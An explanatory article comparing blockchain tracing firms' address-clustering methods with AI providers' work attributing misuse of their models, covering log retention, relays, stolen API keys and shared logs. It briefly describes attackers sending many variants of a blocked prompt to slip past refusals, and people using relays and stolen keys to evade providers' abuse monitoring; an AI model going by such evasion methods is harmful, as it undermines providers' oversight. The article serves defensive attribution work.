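# Blockchain forensics firms and the private attribution of AI misuse

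## How blockchain tracing and AI misuse investigations work

Attribution means working out who is behind an activity. It may only link accounts to each other, or it may identify a person or state. In cryptocurrency, private companies do a large part of this work, which is usually called blockchain forensics. Firms such as Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs study the public records of digital currencies, work out which entries have the same owner, and sell their findings to police forces, tax authorities, banks and others, who use them to freeze money and open cases. More recently, companies that run AI models have begun similar work on their own customers. They look for hackers, propagandists and fraudsters, close their accounts, and describe some cases in public threat reports.

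### Addresses, keys and transactions

A blockchain is a list of transactions that many computers hold in identical copies and that nobody can easily rewrite. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency to use one, began running in January 2009 on a design by the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto. A bank can keep its books private because its customers trust it to refuse a payment from an empty account. Bitcoin has no bank, and Nakamoto argued in *Bitcoin* that the only way to be sure a payer has not already spent a coin is to know of every transaction, so all of them have to be public.

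To use Bitcoin, a person runs software that generates a pair of linked keys. The private key is a secret number used to sign payments. The software derives an address, a string that can receive coins, from the public key. Whoever holds the private key controls the coins sent to that address. People don't have to register or give a name, and one person can make thousands of addresses for free.

Suppose Alice owes Bob 0.7 bitcoin and has received 0.5 at one address and 0.4 at another. Her software creates a transaction that uses those two payments as inputs and has two outputs. One sends 0.7 to Bob's address, and the other sends the remaining 0.2, less a small fee, to a new address of Alice's as change. Alice signs each input with the matching private key, and the software sends the transaction to the network, where miners, the computers that assemble new blocks, add it to the chain. Anyone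 can then look up the two addresses the money left, the two it went to, the amounts and the time, but the record doesn't include Alice's or Bob's name.

This makes Bitcoin pseudonymous and not anonymous. An address works like a pen name. It hides its owner's identity, but its transactions are public, so anyone who connects the address to a person can see everything that person did with it. Nakamoto foresaw part of this problem and advised using a new key pair for every transaction, but conceded that a payment with several inputs, such as Alice's, still reveals that one owner held them all. Tracing firms now use this rule, called the co-spend heuristic, to group addresses. It is usually right but can fail, and users can defeat it by deliberately combining their payments, though few seem to. Hawkins, Levett and Shahandashti (2026), in *No Country for Old Privacy*, searched Bitcoin's ledger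 from September 2016 to April 2025 and found that the joint-payment and coin-swapping techniques they could detect typically made up less than 1% of transactions. They could not count techniques that leave no visible mark, and they suspect that some users have moved to those.

### How tracing became a business

In June 2011 WikiLeaks posted a Bitcoin address on Twitter and said it now accepted anonymous donations. Jeff Garzik, a Bitcoin developer, had warned that police already had statistical techniques for analysing the currency, but no published analysis had settled whether its users were anonymous. Reid and Harrigan (2011) provided one in *An Analysis of Anonymity in the Bitcoin System*. They downloaded every transaction up to 12 July 2011, about a million among 1.25 million public keys, and grouped keys that appeared to belong to the same user. They then added information from outside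 the system and used the result to trace an alleged theft of coins worth about half a million dollars. They needed the outside information because the ledger could be used to group keys but not to identify their owners.

Other researchers refined the method over the next two years, as Bitcoin Magazine's *The Scroll* recounts. Dorit Ron and Adi Shamir analysed the full transaction graph, and Elli Androulaki and colleagues worked out a rule for spotting which output of a payment is the payer's change. In October 2013, *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, by Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, showed how to identify the owners of many addresses at once. The researchers made 344 transactions by joining mining pools, opening accounts at exchanges (companies that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money) and buying goods from merchants. They knew which address in each payment was theirs, so the other had to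 belong to the service. They could then tag that address, meaning label it with the real person or organisation behind it, and one tag was enough to label every other address in the same group. Their stated aim was not to unmask every user, which they thought Bitcoin's design ruled out, but they argued that an agency with the power to subpoena the exchanges would be well placed to find out who was paying whom.

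Four months later, in February 2014, Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had been handling over 70% of the world's Bitcoin transactions, filed for bankruptcy with hundreds of thousands of coins missing. In *Michael Gronager on why he’s building ‘picks and shovels’*, an interview for the Swiss bank Pictet, Gronager recalls that everyone, including the police, assumed the money was gone. He found this absurd because every Bitcoin transaction was public. He had helped set up another exchange, Kraken, in 2011, and later in 2014 he founded Chainalysis with Jan Møller and Jonathan Levin. Its first customers were law-enforcement agencies, because exchanges were then small start-ups with little money.

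Adam Joyce, Tom Robinson and James Smith had started Elliptic in London the year before. TRM Labs followed in 2018. Roberts (2026), in *TRM Labs valuation doubles to $2 billion*, attributes TRM's success to being among the first to help investigators follow newer currencies such as Ethereum and Tron, when the older firms had built their reputations on Bitcoin.

All three firms sell data on who owns what on the blockchain, and software for reading it. Levin told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Jonathan Levin* (2025) that Chainalysis combines the public ledger with open-source intelligence and proprietary data. Customers pay for the proprietary data, which also makes the product hard for outsiders to check. Hawkins and colleagues declined to use Chainalysis or Elliptic for their study because the firms' models change over time, which makes results from different years hard to compare.

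The software comes in two main kinds. Investigators use tracing tools, such as Chainalysis' Reactor, to follow money outwards from one address. Banks and exchanges use screening tools, such as the same firm's KYT ("Know Your Transaction"), to check payments as they happen. A screening tool reports exposure, the share of an address's funds that it links to a flagged source, directly or through intermediaries, and the bank or exchange decides whether to let the payment through. Tax agencies, financial regulators and national-security bodies also buy these products. Chainalysis claims more than 1,500 customers. TRM Labs (2026) counts more than 600 government agencies and private institutions in 75 countries, and Elliptic sells mostly to financial institutions and cryptocurrency businesses.

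How well the tools work is harder to establish than how well they sell. Levin put the illicit proceeds that Chainalysis had helped governments secure at $12.7 billion, which is the company's own estimate and measures money recovered, not how often a trace was right. Some customers grumble about price. Haslhofer, Hanslbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases*, a paper with a Bavarian cybercrime prosecutor among its authors, called the tools often prohibitively expensive and described cases piling up with the few investigators who had access. (Another of the authors works for a Vienna company in the same business.)

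The customers' dependence became plain in November 2026, after an intruder obtained names, usernames, password hashes and live login tokens for all Chainalysis users. The company took Reactor offline, then KYT. Martin (2026), in *Chainalysis warns all users hit in cyber breach involving ‘agentic’ techniques*, noted that the company did not explain how customers were screening transactions in the meantime. Chainalysis said it had no evidence that anyone had altered its attribution data, which could have led banks to block the wrong people's money.

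### Accounts, keys and models

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model and lets customers use it over the internet. A customer opens an account and either types into a chat page or connects their own software with an API key, a secret code that gives the software access to the model and links its use to the account for billing. Every request passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can record what each account asked for and when.

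Using an API key, like using a Bitcoin private key, shows only that somebody had the key, which may have been stolen, sold or shared. Some users also reach a model through a relay, an intermediary that sends many people's requests to the provider through its own accounts, so hundreds of unrelated people can look like one customer.

Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, so its developer does not see how people use it and has no usage to record. Running a model still takes chips, and large models need more of them than most people own. Companies that rent out chips, called compute providers, know who pays and for how many chips, but ordinarily not what the customer is doing with them.

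Providers look mostly for three kinds of misuse. Hackers use models to find weaknesses in software, write malicious code and automate parts of a break-in. People running influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, use them to write posts and comments under the names of invented people. Fraudsters use AI to invent identities, write to huge numbers of victims at once and clone voices, according to TRM Labs' *TRM's Ari Redbord Testifies Before the House Committee on Financial Services* (2026). Redbord was speaking for a company that sells tools to counter such fraud.

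TRM Labs has begun to move from tracing coins to investigating AI-enabled crime more broadly, and its chief executive, Esteban Castaño, told Roberts that AI was "a second growth engine". Its work is not yet the same as that of AI providers. Redbord's list of sources for TRM's newer system includes blockchain data, reports of suspicious transactions, company registries and telephone identifiers, but not AI providers' records of what their customers typed. Those records stay inside the companies, which is the largest difference between the two fields. Anyone can read a blockchain, though it doesn't record users' names. An AI provider may well hold a customer's name and payment details but has no general duty to disclose them.

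### What an attribution claims

"We know who did it" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one of them does not establish the next.

The most modest claim is that a single person or group, not yet identified, controls a set of addresses or accounts, called a cluster. An investigator infers this from the records themselves, such as a transaction that spends funds from two addresses, or two AI accounts paid for with the same card.

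An investigator needs a fact from outside the records, such as a tag from a test purchase, to say that a particular service or organisation runs the cluster. Even a correct tag may not show whose money it is, because an exchange holds many customers' coins at its own addresses. Meiklejohn and colleagues pointed out that when one Mt. Gox customer paid another, the transfer was not recorded on the blockchain. Tracing money to Mt. Gox therefore did not show who owned it afterwards. Similarly, tracing a cluster of AI accounts to a relay does not show who was using them through the relay.

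Holding a person responsible requires evidence about that person. Most exchanges must verify their customers' identities through know-your-customer checks, and a court order can reveal the name on an account. That name may belong to someone who lent or sold the account or had their identity stolen, so investigators also look for evidence tying the individual to the activity itself, such as a seized computer with the private keys on it. The prosecution over Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that pooled users' coins to hide which deposit funded which withdrawal, depended on linking addresses to the man accused of running the service.

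Showing that a state directs the person requires evidence of a relationship, such as orders, wages, or a post in a ministry or army unit. Where the person lives and what language they write in are weak evidence of who gives them instructions.

A recent theft illustrates the levels. On the afternoon of October 29, 2026, someone drained about $6.4 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), published the next day, traces the coins to wallets under the attacker's control. (A wallet is the software or set of addresses that holds someone's coins.) It describes how the attacker used one wallet to exchange stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze, for currency that nobody can freeze. In nearly 20 minutes, the attacker exchanged $325 million in stablecoins for $285 million in Ethereum's currency, losing $40 million for the sake of speed.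 The freezes began 54 minutes after the theft started. They required knowing which wallets held the stolen coins, but not who controlled those wallets. Similarly, an AI provider can close a cluster of abusive accounts without knowing who is behind them.

Chainalysis went further and assessed, from blockchain activity in the hours after the theft, that it was the work of TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group that steals to fund the regime. Such activity is evidence of a group's involvement when it matches the group's known habits or leads to wallets from its earlier thefts, but it cannot by itself show who gives the group its orders. For that, a tracing firm has to rely on what governments and others have concluded about earlier cases, and if they were wrong, so is the new attribution. Chainalysis also linked a set of wallets to a government without naming any person, so the four claims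 need not come in order.

Each added claim also adds a chance of error. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure that a set of addresses belongs together, 90% sure, if so, which group runs them, and 80% sure, if both are right, that a state directs the group. The probability that all three judgements are right is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68%. That leaves nearly one chance in three that at least one is wrong, even though each is likely to be right on its own.

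### The order of the work

An investigation in either field goes through much the same steps, although blockchain methods suit AI better at some of them than at others:

1. Get the records, from a public ledger or from a company's private logs.
2. Group the addresses or accounts that seem to have one operator.
3. Start from an incident, such as a theft or a break-in, and follow it back to an account.
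4. Name the person or organisation behind the account.
5. Measure how often such attributions turn out wrong.
6. Share the finding with police, governments and other companies.
7. Defend it in court if someone contests it.
8. Protect the people whom the work exposes to surveillance or wrongly flags.

No AI provider has logs of what someone does with an open-weight model on rented chips, so the first step of an investigation misses that person. Investigators would look instead at the compute provider's records, which call for different methods.

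## Getting the records: a public ledger and private AI logs

Tracing firms work from a ledger that contains little beyond addresses, amounts and times. An AI provider's logs can include every word a suspect typed, but the provider deletes most logs within weeks.

### What a blockchain records

A computer that joins the Bitcoin network as a full node downloads every transaction since January 2009, several hundred gigabytes of data, and checks each one. It rejects any payment that spends coins it has no record of. Nobody can leave out a transaction and still spend the money it moved, so the record of Bitcoin's own transactions is complete.

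Hashes make old entries hard to change. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Each block of transactions contains the hash of the block before it. If someone altered a payment from 2014, the hash of its block would no longer match the one stored in the next block. The forger would have to redo that block and every later one, each of which takes an enormous amount of computation. Computers on the network can briefly disagree about the last few minutes of payments, but older payments are in practice fixed and the same for everyone.

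A public ledger lets other people repeat a trace. A rival firm, a defendant's expert or a student can download the same transactions and follow the same coins, even years later. Hawkins and colleagues went back to September 2016 without any company's permission. Outsiders cannot repeat the labelling, because the tags come from a tracing firm's own database. A critic can confirm that coins moved from one address to another, but not that the second address belongs to a drug market.

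The ledger also omits a good deal. Transfers between customers of one exchange, like those at Mt. Gox, appear only in the exchange's own database, so an investigator has to ask the exchange for them. Privacy coins such as Monero have public ledgers that conceal the sender, the recipient and the amount, so an investigator who sees someone swap bitcoin for Monero may lose track of the money there. Mixers make transfers harder to trace within Bitcoin itself.

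A payer also does not have to state what a payment is for, which limited Chainalysis' study of the relays that sell Chinese customers access to American AI models. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (Chainalysis, 2026) reports that payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose above normal in the days after a new American model came out. The company suspects that customers were rushing to try the model, but says its data cannot confirm the cause. It also surveyed 100 relays and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins. Relays also take ordinary money through services such as WeChat, and those payments never reach a blockchain.

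### What AI providers keep

A log of requests to an AI model often shows the user's purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose Korean-speaking operators drafted phishing emails about cryptocurrency, worked on code for stealing saved passwords, and were active at hours that fit East Asian time zones. A blockchain records the times of transactions but none of these other details.

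Even so, the text of the logs may not show whether someone misused the model. OpenAI reports that its models refused openly malicious requests, so hackers asked for innocent-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them outside its platform, where the company could not verify what they did. Many of the requests would have been ordinary work for a software developer.

Retention rules determine how much of this an investigator will find. The table gives the current rules for business customers, taken from OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and Google Cloud's page on abuse monitoring.

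| Service | Ordinary requests | Requests flagged as possible misuse | Opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | With OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years, and automated risk scores up to 7 | By agreement, except for the strongest models |
| Google Cloud | No abuse log | Prompts for up to 90 days | On request, and automatic for customers with a "Master Agreement" |

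Retention rules can differ within one company. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company keeps developers' Gemini API prompts, context and answers for 55 days. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a conversation from its systems within 30 days after a consumer deletes it, unless automated checks have flagged it. OpenAI removes deleted chats on its business plans within 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them. Suspects can therefore start the deletion of their AI logs, which Bitcoin users cannot do with their records on the public ledger.

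AI providers keep logs longest when automated checks flagged them at the time. If an attack looked harmless while it was happening, a provider that learns of it two months later may no longer have the logs.

Customers who opt out usually have zero data retention, so the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. The two leading American AI companies have recently handled this differently. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its strongest models, and its *API and data retention* now lists six of them, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company requires retention because some attacks only become visible across many requests. For instance, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a blocked prompt, hoping one gets through.

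OpenAI wants to spot such patterns without keeping the content, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Under the plan in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), prompts and answers would stay on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems would look for misuse and send OpenAI only its type and severity. Customers could then choose whether to share more.

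This arrangement protects privacy but complicates attribution, because a customer suspected of misuse holds the evidence. OpenAI can withdraw the arrangement from a particular customer to investigate a severe risk, but it commits in its documentation to telling the customer in writing first.

Evidence may also be held by another company. Under Anthropic's rules, Amazon or Google keeps the retained data when a customer uses Claude through its cloud. Google Cloud requires customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

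### Models that run without a provider

Only the person running an open-weight model could log its use, so misuse of this kind is very hard to measure.

Decoys provide some indirect evidence. Vectoral, which sells fraud detection, put 14 servers online that looked like privately run AI models carelessly left open. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, counted 426,832 requests from 11,312 IP addresses over four weeks. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Requests to generate anything came from only about 6% of the IP addresses, and roughly three-quarters of all requests just checked which models or software versions were there.

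So a few hundred strangers tried to use what they thought was someone else's model. On a real server, only the owner could have noticed. The figures are little help in estimating how many people misuse models they run themselves, because a decoy can't detect that use. Much of the scanning may also have been automated cataloguing.

### Relays and freeloading

Relays hide their users even from a provider that keeps logs. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Team Cymru, a security company, confirmed 10,867 relays from eight days of scanning data and later counted more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single host could supply all the missing records.

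Team Cymru could see which IP addresses connected to the relays but could not read the prompts. It found that more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong had connected to one group of 304 relays, mostly in the United States, and uploaded about 14 terabytes in eight days. Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic and uploaded 58 times as much data as they downloaded. The researchers thought this could fit large-scale automated querying, but could not tell whether it was distillation (training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers). Coding assistants that resend long files with every request would also upload much more than they download.

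The researchers thus had the customers' IP addresses and Anthropic had the text of their conversations, but neither had both. The relay operator may have both, because the software that most relays run includes billing for each user and a feature for inspecting prompts. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that logs from relays "may have become a commodity", traded for purposes that include training models and targeted fraud. If so, records linking customers to their conversations exist, but the people who hold them have little reason to help an investigator.

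Most of what passes through a relay may be innocent. ChinaTalk lists professors, students, software developers and hobbyists among the users, and Cimpanu (2026) notes in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* that companies typically run such gateways to store repeated queries and save money. According to MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, this mixture makes malicious activity hard to detect. A provider that closes a relay's accounts also cuts off its innocent users.

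In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026), Hou, Wang and colleagues studied software that turns free access to chatbots and coding assistants into a service that other programs can use. They found 513 such open-source projects, 93% of them started in 2026, drawing on 64 AI services. They mention a project that let coding tools run on the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle. The company that supplied the chatbot's model would presumably have seen those requests as coming from Chipotle.

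Hou and colleagues traced 1,588 routes to a model, and 304 of them could choose or switch between accounts, so one person's requests can end up under many accounts. But the researchers counted projects rather than users, and the ten most popular projects had 89% of all the projects' GitHub stars. Many of the others may have hardly any users.

### Stolen keys

When a thief uses a stolen API key, the provider's records point to the key's owner, who is a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers the company suspects are members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They stole their targets' AI keys during several break-ins and used one key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe a blockchain-based identity service and continue an attack on a nonprofit.

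Billing records alone would have led investigators to the wrong organisation. The requests pointed to someone else, because one of the hackers also used the access to keep building a shop for stolen payment cards, on a website whose name imitated that of the French national police. The main advantage of AI logs over a ledger is that the text of the requests can show that the person using the account is not the customer.

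They can do so only while the provider still has them. Suppose thieves use a key for three weeks, and its owner notices a strange bill five weeks after they began. A provider that deletes unflagged requests after 30 days will already have deleted those from the first five days. It will have deleted the rest by just over seven weeks after the first request.

Some thieves are much easier to notice. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker hijacked a company's cloud account and sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. Others run up large bills before anyone notices, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands.

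A thief who steals a Bitcoin private key has to move the coins, and everyone can then see which address received them. With a stolen API key, the thief receives only text. The provider may know which IP address the text went to, but that address could belong to a relay or a rented server.

### Several providers at once

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform" and may involve different AI models at different stages. In one example from the company's 2025 report, an influence operation that was probably Russian used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. In another, a group of Chinese-language accounts wrote phishing emails with ChatGPT and researched how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not tell whether the group did automate it,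 or with which model. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the group could have run one privately, leaving no log of that work with any provider.

When money crosses from one blockchain to another, an investigator can often look up the records on both. Nobody can do the same across ChatGPT and Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic each read only their own logs. OpenAI linked people it had banned the year before to an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed, but only because Anthropic had published a detailed report. Without that report, neither company would have known that the same people ran both operations.

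### Could a shared log do the ledger's job?

AI providers could fairly easily copy the ledger's protection against later tampering. A provider would hash each request as it arrived. Every hour, it would combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, repeat until one hash was left, and publish that hash. Bitcoin already does this with the transactions in each block, using a structure called a Merkle tree. If a case reached court months later, the provider would hand over the suspect's requests with some of the intermediate hashes, and anyone could use them to recalculate the published hash. If the provider had changed a word, the results would not match. Proving that one request belonged to a batch of a million would take only about 20 intermediate hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves roughly one. The court would not see anyone else's requests.

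Anthropic already keeps something similar for a narrower purpose. When its staff read a customer's retained conversations, the company records the access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. The log guards against snooping by employees but doesn't help an outsider check the conversations themselves.

Publishing hashes would not guarantee a complete or accurate log, because the provider could leave out or invent requests before calculating them. Honest customers could check that their own requests were there, but a hacker would be unlikely to report a missing one. A record as permanent as Bitcoin's would also require keeping everyone's conversations forever, because once the provider deletes a request, its hash alone can't show what the request said.

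That would intrude on privacy much more than Bitcoin's ledger does. People can tolerate a public ledger partly because its entries contain pseudonyms and amounts, while prompts include medical worries, trade secrets and the names of friends. Restricting the log to AI companies and the police would help, but a single store of almost everybody's requests would still be an obvious target for thieves. The November 2026 breach at Chainalysis shows the risk, although it exposed only customers' login details.

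A more modest plan would pool only identifiers from accounts that providers had already banned, such as email and IP addresses. This might have let OpenAI and Anthropic connect that influence operation sooner, if its operators had reused any. Hashing the identifiers would do little to hide the IP addresses. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, and a graphics card can hash them all in seconds, so anyone with the list could work out which were on it. Mixing a secret key into the hashes would prevent that, but someone would have to be trusted with the key. If a banned account had used a relay, sharing the relay's IP address would also cast suspicion on everyone else who had used it.

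The best compromise is probably for the provider to keep a tamper-evident log and open the disputed accounts to a court or a defendant's expert. This would expose almost no additional data. It would also suit OpenAI's plan for customers to hold their own content, since a customer could delete evidence but not alter it undetected. Rivals and academics still couldn't repeat an attribution as they can on a blockchain, and the log wouldn't reveal who was behind a relay or a stolen key. Pooling everyone's requests wouldn't reliably reveal that either, and the most determined abusers could avoid the pool by running an open-weight model.

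## Grouping blockchain addresses by owner

One person can create thousands of addresses for free, so an investigator can learn little from a ledger without working out which addresses belong together. Tracing firms do this with heuristics, rules that are usually right but can fail. The strongest is based on how Bitcoin's signatures work, and the rest on the habits of people and their software, which change over time.

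### Addresses that spend together

When Alice paid Bob 0.7 bitcoin from two addresses, her software had to sign with each address's private key, or the network would have rejected the payment. So either one person held both keys, or two people agreed to sign the same transaction. Because strangers rarely pay for things together, the co-spend heuristic assumes that one person owns both addresses.

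Two addresses can also be linked through a third. For example, a ledger might have three transactions, one that spends from addresses A and B, one from B and C, and one from D and E. A and C never appear in the same transaction, but each shares an owner with B, so A, B and C form one cluster. D and E form a separate one.

Software can do this for the whole ledger in one pass. It starts with every address in its own group and reads the transactions one by one, merging the groups that each transaction's inputs belong to. Programmers call this method union-find. *BlockSci* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2017) describes a free blockchain analysis tool that uses it.

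Meiklejohn and colleagues applied the co-spend heuristic to the 12 million public keys on Bitcoin's ledger in April 2013 and concluded that they belonged to at most 6.6 million users. They thought the true number was much lower. For instance, they found through test purchases that 20 of the clusters belonged to Mt. Gox, which seems to have kept its funds in separate groups of addresses and never spent from two groups in the same transaction. A cluster can therefore be correct but include only some of its owner's addresses.

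A flaw in some lightweight Bitcoin software revealed which addresses were in each user's wallet, so the co-spend rule could be tested on real wallets. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016) reports that the rule alone could identify more than 69% of those addresses. (Fretter worked for Elliptic.) The paper attributes this partly to carelessness, since many people reuse addresses, against Nakamoto's advice, and many wallets combine coins in ways that create avoidable links. Big services also form very large clusters. In 2016, 1,955 clusters of at least 1,000 addresses contained 16% of all addresses on the ledger, so identifying a few thousand owners would reveal one side of a great many payments.

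An outsider can provoke a co-spend with a dust attack, in which they send a tiny amount of bitcoin to an address they are curious about. If the owner's wallet later spends that dust along with other coins, the transaction links the addresses that held them. Bitcoin Magazine cites a study of data up to 2017 in which suspected dust attacks made up only 0.008% of transactions but allowed analysts to cluster 0.14% of the addresses that would otherwise have stayed isolated.

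### How one wrong link spreads

Suppose the small ledger has a fourth transaction with C and D as inputs, and the owners of C and D are different people who made the payment together. The rule merges their clusters into one group of five addresses. Only four of the group's ten address pairs share an owner: A–B, A–C, B–C and D–E. The other six, which pair A, B or C with D or E, are false matches.

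Wrongly joining a cluster of *m* addresses to a cluster of *n* creates *m* × *n* false pairs. Adding one stray address to a cluster of 1,000 creates 1,000 false pairs, while merging two clusters of 1,000 creates a million. Both errors come from a single wrong link, so the number of wrong links is a poor measure of the damage.

The union-find algorithm cannot undo a mistaken merge because it only merges groups, and the ledger has no entry that shows that two addresses have different owners. Harrigan and Fretter knew of no published rule for splitting a cluster.

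The co-spend heuristic, which assigns addresses spent from in the same transaction to one owner, failed badly on Mt. Gox. The exchange let customers deposit money by uploading a private key, then moved coins from many uploaded keys in a single transaction. A customer might have spent from addresses X and Y together and later uploaded the key to X. If Mt. Gox then spent from X along with a stranger's address, Z, the heuristic would assign all three to one owner, although Y belongs to the customer and Z came from someone else. Repeated across many customers, such errors produced a cluster of more than 10 million addresses.

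Mt. Gox had all the keys it signed with, but several people can know the same key. Meiklejohn and colleagues give the example of Casascius, a company that sold physical coins with a private key inside. The company had known the key, the buyer learned it, and an exchange learned it too if the buyer redeemed the coin there. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore defined an address's controller as whoever is expected to make its payments, who may not be the person who owns the money.

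Harrigan and Fretter found that when two large clusters merge, the rule may have made a mistake. Large clusters normally grow by absorbing small ones, most often a single address at a time, and rarely merge with each other. They looked at the 0.01% of transactions that caused the biggest jumps in cluster size while Mt. Gox was operating. Most of these transactions spent coins from the Mt. Gox cluster.

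### CoinJoin

Some Bitcoin users deliberately combine their coins in one transaction, called a CoinJoin, to hide whose money went where. Suppose five people each put in 0.1 bitcoin, plus a little for fees, and each gives a new address to receive 0.1 back. A server called a coordinator collects the inputs and addresses, and every wallet receives the same draft transaction. Each wallet checks that its owner gets the right amount back and then signs only for its own input, so nobody has to hand over a private key or trust the coordinator with any money.

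The ledger then shows five inputs and five outputs of equal value. They can be matched in 120 ways, and nothing in the transaction makes one more likely than another. An investigator following one person's coins has five equally good candidates for the next address.

CoinJoin also corrupts existing clusters. If each of the five people already had a cluster of 100 addresses, applying the co-spend heuristic to their transaction would merge the clusters and wrongly link 100,000 pairs of addresses. This harms people who took no part in any mixing, because an analyst may blame one member of the merged cluster for what another did.

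Svenda, Gavenda and colleagues (2026), in *CoinJoin ecosystem insights for Wasabi 1.x, Wasabi 2.x and Whirlpool*, count more than 391,000 bitcoins mixed since 2018 through the three leading designs. The FBI shut down Whirlpool in April 2024, and the company that ran the main Wasabi coordinator closed it five weeks later, citing legal uncertainty. Other people set up new coordinators, and one of them, kruw.io, now handles 99% of the coins entering these mixes. Wasabi's activity is now higher than before the shutdowns. The researchers estimate that an average transaction there has more than 70 participants. Some are criminals, including the North Korean hackers who stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and others don't want strangers to see their finances.

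Tracing firms deal with CoinJoin transactions by identifying them and leaving them out of clusters. The equal outputs that protect the participants also make the transactions conspicuous, since few ordinary payments have dozens of inputs and repeated round amounts. Kalodner and colleagues built such an exception into their tool. Chainalysis can also skip these transactions when it builds clusters, according to Elizabeth Bisbee, an expert witness for the prosecution in the Bitcoin Fog case. Her statement appears in the court's 2024 ruling, which a Tampa criminal-defence website quotes at length in *Heuristic*.

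Skipping CoinJoins prevents false merges but doesn't recover the lost trail. The filter can also wrongly skip a single-owner payment that resembles a CoinJoin, or miss a CoinJoin with an unusual shape. Svenda and colleagues reduce the first error by checking whether a suspected CoinJoin connects to others, since participants often mix the same coins several times. They also found a significant coordinator, active from May to November 2024, that earlier researchers hadn't known about.

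PayJoins are harder to filter. In a PayJoin, the person receiving the money adds one of their own coins to the payment. The transaction has a few inputs and two outputs, like Alice's payment to Bob, but the inputs belong to different people. A PayJoin therefore merges clusters in the same way that C and D were merged above. Because PayJoins can look like any other payment, nobody can reliably count them.

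### Spotting the change

Co-spend can't cluster an address that never spends alongside another. Many such addresses hold change, like the 0.2 bitcoin that Alice's payment returned to her. Bitcoin doesn't mark change, but if an investigator could tell which of a payment's two outputs it was, that address would join the payer's cluster. A good rule for identifying change could apply to many payments, since about three-quarters of Bitcoin transactions up to mid-2021 had exactly two spendable outputs.

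Meiklejohn and colleagues based their rule on how wallets behaved in 2013. Most wallets automatically created a new address for change without showing it to the user, while people often reused their receiving addresses. So if exactly one output of a payment went to an address that had never appeared before, the researchers labelled that output as change. They made no guess when both addresses were new, or when the payer sent change back to one of the paying addresses.

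The researchers then checked the labels for mistakes. A change address should receive money only once, so if one received money again, the label was probably wrong. This happened to 13% of the labelled addresses. Many of these addresses had been labelled correctly but belonged to customers of Satoshi Dice, a betting game that paid winnings back to the address that had placed the bet. Excluding those payments reduced the error rate to 1%, and waiting a week before labelling an address reduced it further, to 0.17%.

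The test could not catch mistakes that left no trace, such as mislabelling Bob's address as Alice's change when Bob never used that address again. The researchers still ended up with a cluster of 1.6 million keys that combined Mt. Gox, the drug market Silk Road and the payment company BitPay. They then excluded two more odd patterns in how some wallets handled change and removed a handful of other errors by hand. After that, the 1,070 addresses they had tagged themselves were enough to name the owners of over 1.8 million addresses.

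*Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (Möser and Narayanan, 2021) describes a better way to test change rules. Suppose someone pays from addresses A and B, and the change goes to a new address, C. If the same person later spends from A and C together, the co-spend heuristic shows that C was the change address in the earlier payment. Möser and Narayanan collected 35 million payments whose change address was revealed this way and used them to score 26 change rules.

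Some of the rules are based on the amounts paid. People tend to pay round amounts, so if one output is 0.7 bitcoin and the other is 0.1997, the second is probably the change. Other rules are based on differences between wallet software. Bitcoin transactions have a field called locktime, which can postpone a payment. Some wallets always set it to zero, while others fill in a recent value. If Alice's wallet always uses zero, and the coins in one output later move in a transaction with a different value, that output probably went to someone else.

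Most of these rules made few mistakes, but each typically identified the change in only 10% to 30% of payments. Combining the rules by vote identified 39% of the change outputs while mistaking a payment for change 0.06% of the time. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, identified 82% at the same error rate.

The 82% figure may be too high for careful criminals. The test payments came from people who later spent their change together with an old address, a mistake that cautious users avoid. The test also relies on the co-spend heuristic being correct, although the researchers removed the CoinJoins they could detect.

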